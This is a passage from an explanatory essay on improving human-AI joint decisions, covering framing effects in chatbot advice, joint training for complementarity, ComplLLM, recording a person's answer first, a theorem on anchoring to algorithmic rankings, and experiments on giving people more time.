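A user can check whether the wording of a problem affects a model's advice by asking again with different wording. Suppose the health official describes the outcomes of the disease problem to a chatbot as deaths, and it recommends the gamble. If she opens a new conversation and describes them as lives saved, a model with a strong framing effect will recommend the sure option. The facts are the same in both versions, so the conflict suggests that the wording determined the advice.

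This works better when the framing effect is large. The largest shift that Pilli and Nallur found in GPT-4.1 was roughly from 97% to 3%, at which asking once under each wording would produce conflicting answers 94% of the time. With a shift from 68% to 32%, like people's, the answers would conflict 56% of the time. A model that chose at random would give conflicting answers 50% of the time, so the official would have to ask perhaps 20 times under each wording to detect the weaker effect.

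Asking for both versions takes more queries, and it takes work to write a second version that really is equivalent. For instance, "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, while "400 people will die" suggests an exact number. Conflicting answers give the official a reason not to treat either one as confirmation, but they don't show which programme is better. She still has to compare the programmes, considering both the deaths and the survivors.

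Framing experiments already give models both wordings of a problem, but they do so to measure the bias. To test the method as a remedy, researchers could show people the model's answers to both wordings and check whether the wording then influences people's own choices less.

### Training for the joint result

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own, but the most accurate model may not be the best partner for a person. Suppose two types of case are equally common, and a person is right on 95% of the first type and 60% of the second. One model is right on 80% of each type. Another is right on 60% of the first type and 90% of the second, or 75% overall. If the person handles the first type and the model handles the second, the pair is right 87.5% of the time with the more accurate model and 92.5% with the less accurate one.

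Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained programs for this kind of teamwork. Their program first looks at a case, x, and decides whether to consult a person at a cost c. If it does, q(x) is 1, and otherwise q(x) is 0. The correct answer is y, the person's answer is h, the program's prediction is m, and u is the value of a prediction given the correct answer. Training aims to maximise the average over all cases of

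q(x) · [u(y, m(x, h)) − c] + (1 − q(x)) · u(y, m(x))

Ordinary training optimizes only u(y, m(x)), the value of the program's predictions when it works alone. In joint training, the penalty depends on a mixture of the person's answer and the program's, where q is the weight on the person's answer and can take any value between 0 and 1. If q is 0.9 for a case, the program's prediction makes up only 10% of the mixture, so a mistake there adds little to the penalty. Training therefore improves the program mainly on the cases it will have to handle itself.

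Wilder and colleagues tested joint training on classifying galaxies and on detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They report that the teams of people and programs achieved complementarity. Joint training also changed the programs' errors by putting more emphasis on cases that people found difficult. The benefits were largest when the program was too simple to learn the whole task and when some errors were more serious than others. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the work that, for more complex programs, joint training improved modestly or not at all on training the program first and deciding afterwards when to consult people. The advantage may therefore be small for today's much larger models.

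The method needs many cases with known correct answers, along with a record of how people answered them, and it adapts the model to those particular people. In the galaxy task, the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers, so training could not correct an error that most volunteers shared.

In these teams the program chose when to ask a person. When a person makes the final decision instead, training has to account for how she responds to advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) does this by penalizing errors in the final decision, which depends on the case, the person's own judgment and the model's recommendation. It describes a trade-off between complementing people and agreeing with them. In the example with two types of case, the less accurate model is wrong on 40% of the cases where the person is nearly always right. If she notices this and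 ignores the model entirely, she will be right on only 77.5% of all cases.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to supply information that an existing recommendation lacks. For example, a doctor might have a radiology report and a program's estimate, based on the X-ray image, of the probability of heart disease. The language model reads both and lists findings from the report that could improve the decision. The training objective is

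(value of the best decision given the recommendation and the findings) − (value of the best decision given the recommendation alone)

averaged over past cases.

Suppose the program puts the probability that the patient is ill at 30%, and the best decision at that level is not to treat. If the report mentions fluid in the lungs, which raises the probability to 70%, the best decision may change. If it does, and the patient turns out to be ill, the model is rewarded for pointing out the fluid. It gets no reward for a finding that the program's estimate already reflects, since the probability would stay at 30%, or for one that isn't in the report. It is also rewarded for listing nothing when there is nothing useful to add.

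This training addresses correlation neglect because it gives the doctor findings that the recommendation doesn't already contain. Guo and colleagues report that the model recovered information they had withheld from a recommendation, and that its output improved people's decisions in a controlled study. That study was about content moderation and compared particular groups of annotators with the average annotator, so it can't show whether the method corrects an error that annotators in general share. For heart disease, the labels came from blood tests, which provide a more independent check.

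Training the model requires past cases that include the recommendation, the text and the outcome. The trained model may not suit a new task, just as Byun and Wilder's combined forecasts sometimes did much worse on a new topic.

### Recording the person's answer first

A change in procedure can keep the person's judgment independent without changing the model. If she writes down her answer before she sees the model's, and keeps her answer out of the prompt, neither estimate can influence the other. Averaging the two then brings its full benefit, which it can't do if either has already moved towards the other.

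*Deciding Fast and Slow* cites work by Park and colleagues on making people deliberate before they see a prediction, and by Buçinca and colleagues on related procedures intended to reduce overreliance on AI. But an independent first answer doesn't guarantee a good final one. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people answered and stated their confidence before they saw the advice, and the advice still made them more overconfident. The procedure also takes more time because the person has to work through every case herself, and she may become attached to her first answer. A fixed rule for combining her first answer with the model's would avoid that attachment, but would also keep her from using the model's reasons.

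### Why anchoring on a ranking removes the gain

A theorem in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) shows how much can depend on keeping the person's judgment separate from the algorithm's. In the paper's model, an algorithm ranks a set of options and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. Both rank the options with random mistakes. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy.

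Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, and φ is 1 for both the doctor and the algorithm. Each alone ranks the correct diagnosis first 66.5% of the time. If the algorithm shows its top two and the doctor chooses between them using her own independent ranking, she picks the correct one 69.3% of the time. Donahue and colleagues prove that the pair always does better than either alone when the two are equally accurate, their rankings are independent and the algorithm shows exactly two options.

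Now suppose the doctor takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, so that her ranking only varies randomly around it. With the same φ, she chooses the algorithm's first diagnosis 73% of the time and its second 27% of the time. The first is correct in 66.5% of cases and the second in 24.5%, and her choice between them is unrelated to which one is right. She therefore picks the correct diagnosis 55.2% of the time, less often than if she always chose the algorithm's first diagnosis.

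The theorem is that full anchoring always makes the pair worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each of them is and however many options the algorithm shows, as long as it shows at least two and leaves at least one out. The proof pairs each case in which the person rescues the best option, by choosing it when the algorithm ranked another first, with a case in which she loses it, by choosing another when the algorithm ranked it first. Swapping the best option and the algorithm's first choice in both rankings turns the first case into the second. The swap makes the algorithm's ranking more accurate and so more probable, but leaves the probability of the person's ranking unchanged, because that depends only on how far her ranking departs from the algorithm's. She is therefore more likely to lose the best option than to rescue it.

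Real people rarely discard their own knowledge so completely. Donahue and colleagues used simulations to study partial anchoring, and found that the pair could still do better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. Showing the algorithm's options in no particular order might weaken the anchoring, but the person would lose any information the order contained. Any shortlist can also omit the correct answer. In the example, the doctor can't choose the correct diagnosis 9% of the time because it isn't on the list.

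Even without anchoring, the gain disappears once the algorithm is somewhat better than the person. If the algorithm in the example were right 70.6% of the time on its own, the pair would be right 70.5% of the time.

### Giving people more time

If people have already seen the advice, more time may help them move away from it. In the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw an AI's prediction for each student and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. In eight cases where the AI was right, the researchers showed the opposite prediction. People rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

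The second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether this leads to better decisions. The researchers gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. They also told one group whether it was low or high.

| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
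| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time based on its confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with its confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right 60% of the time. People without the AI gave the same answer as it in only 62.3% of cases, which implies that at least one of the two was right about 80% of the time. Combining their answers could therefore have improved accuracy substantially, but none of the groups with the AI did better than people without it.

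More time on the difficult cases made little difference by itself. Combined with the confidence label, it helped people reject wrong predictions, but they still did much worse on those cases than people who had never seen the AI's answer. When the AI was confident, people whose time depended on its confidence had less time and agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the group that always had about 18 seconds. The lower agreement made them less accurate when the AI was right. The researchers suspect that giving people extra time only when the AI was unsure made it seem less reliable than it was. No group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the improvement may have come from the label alone, which would take no extra time.
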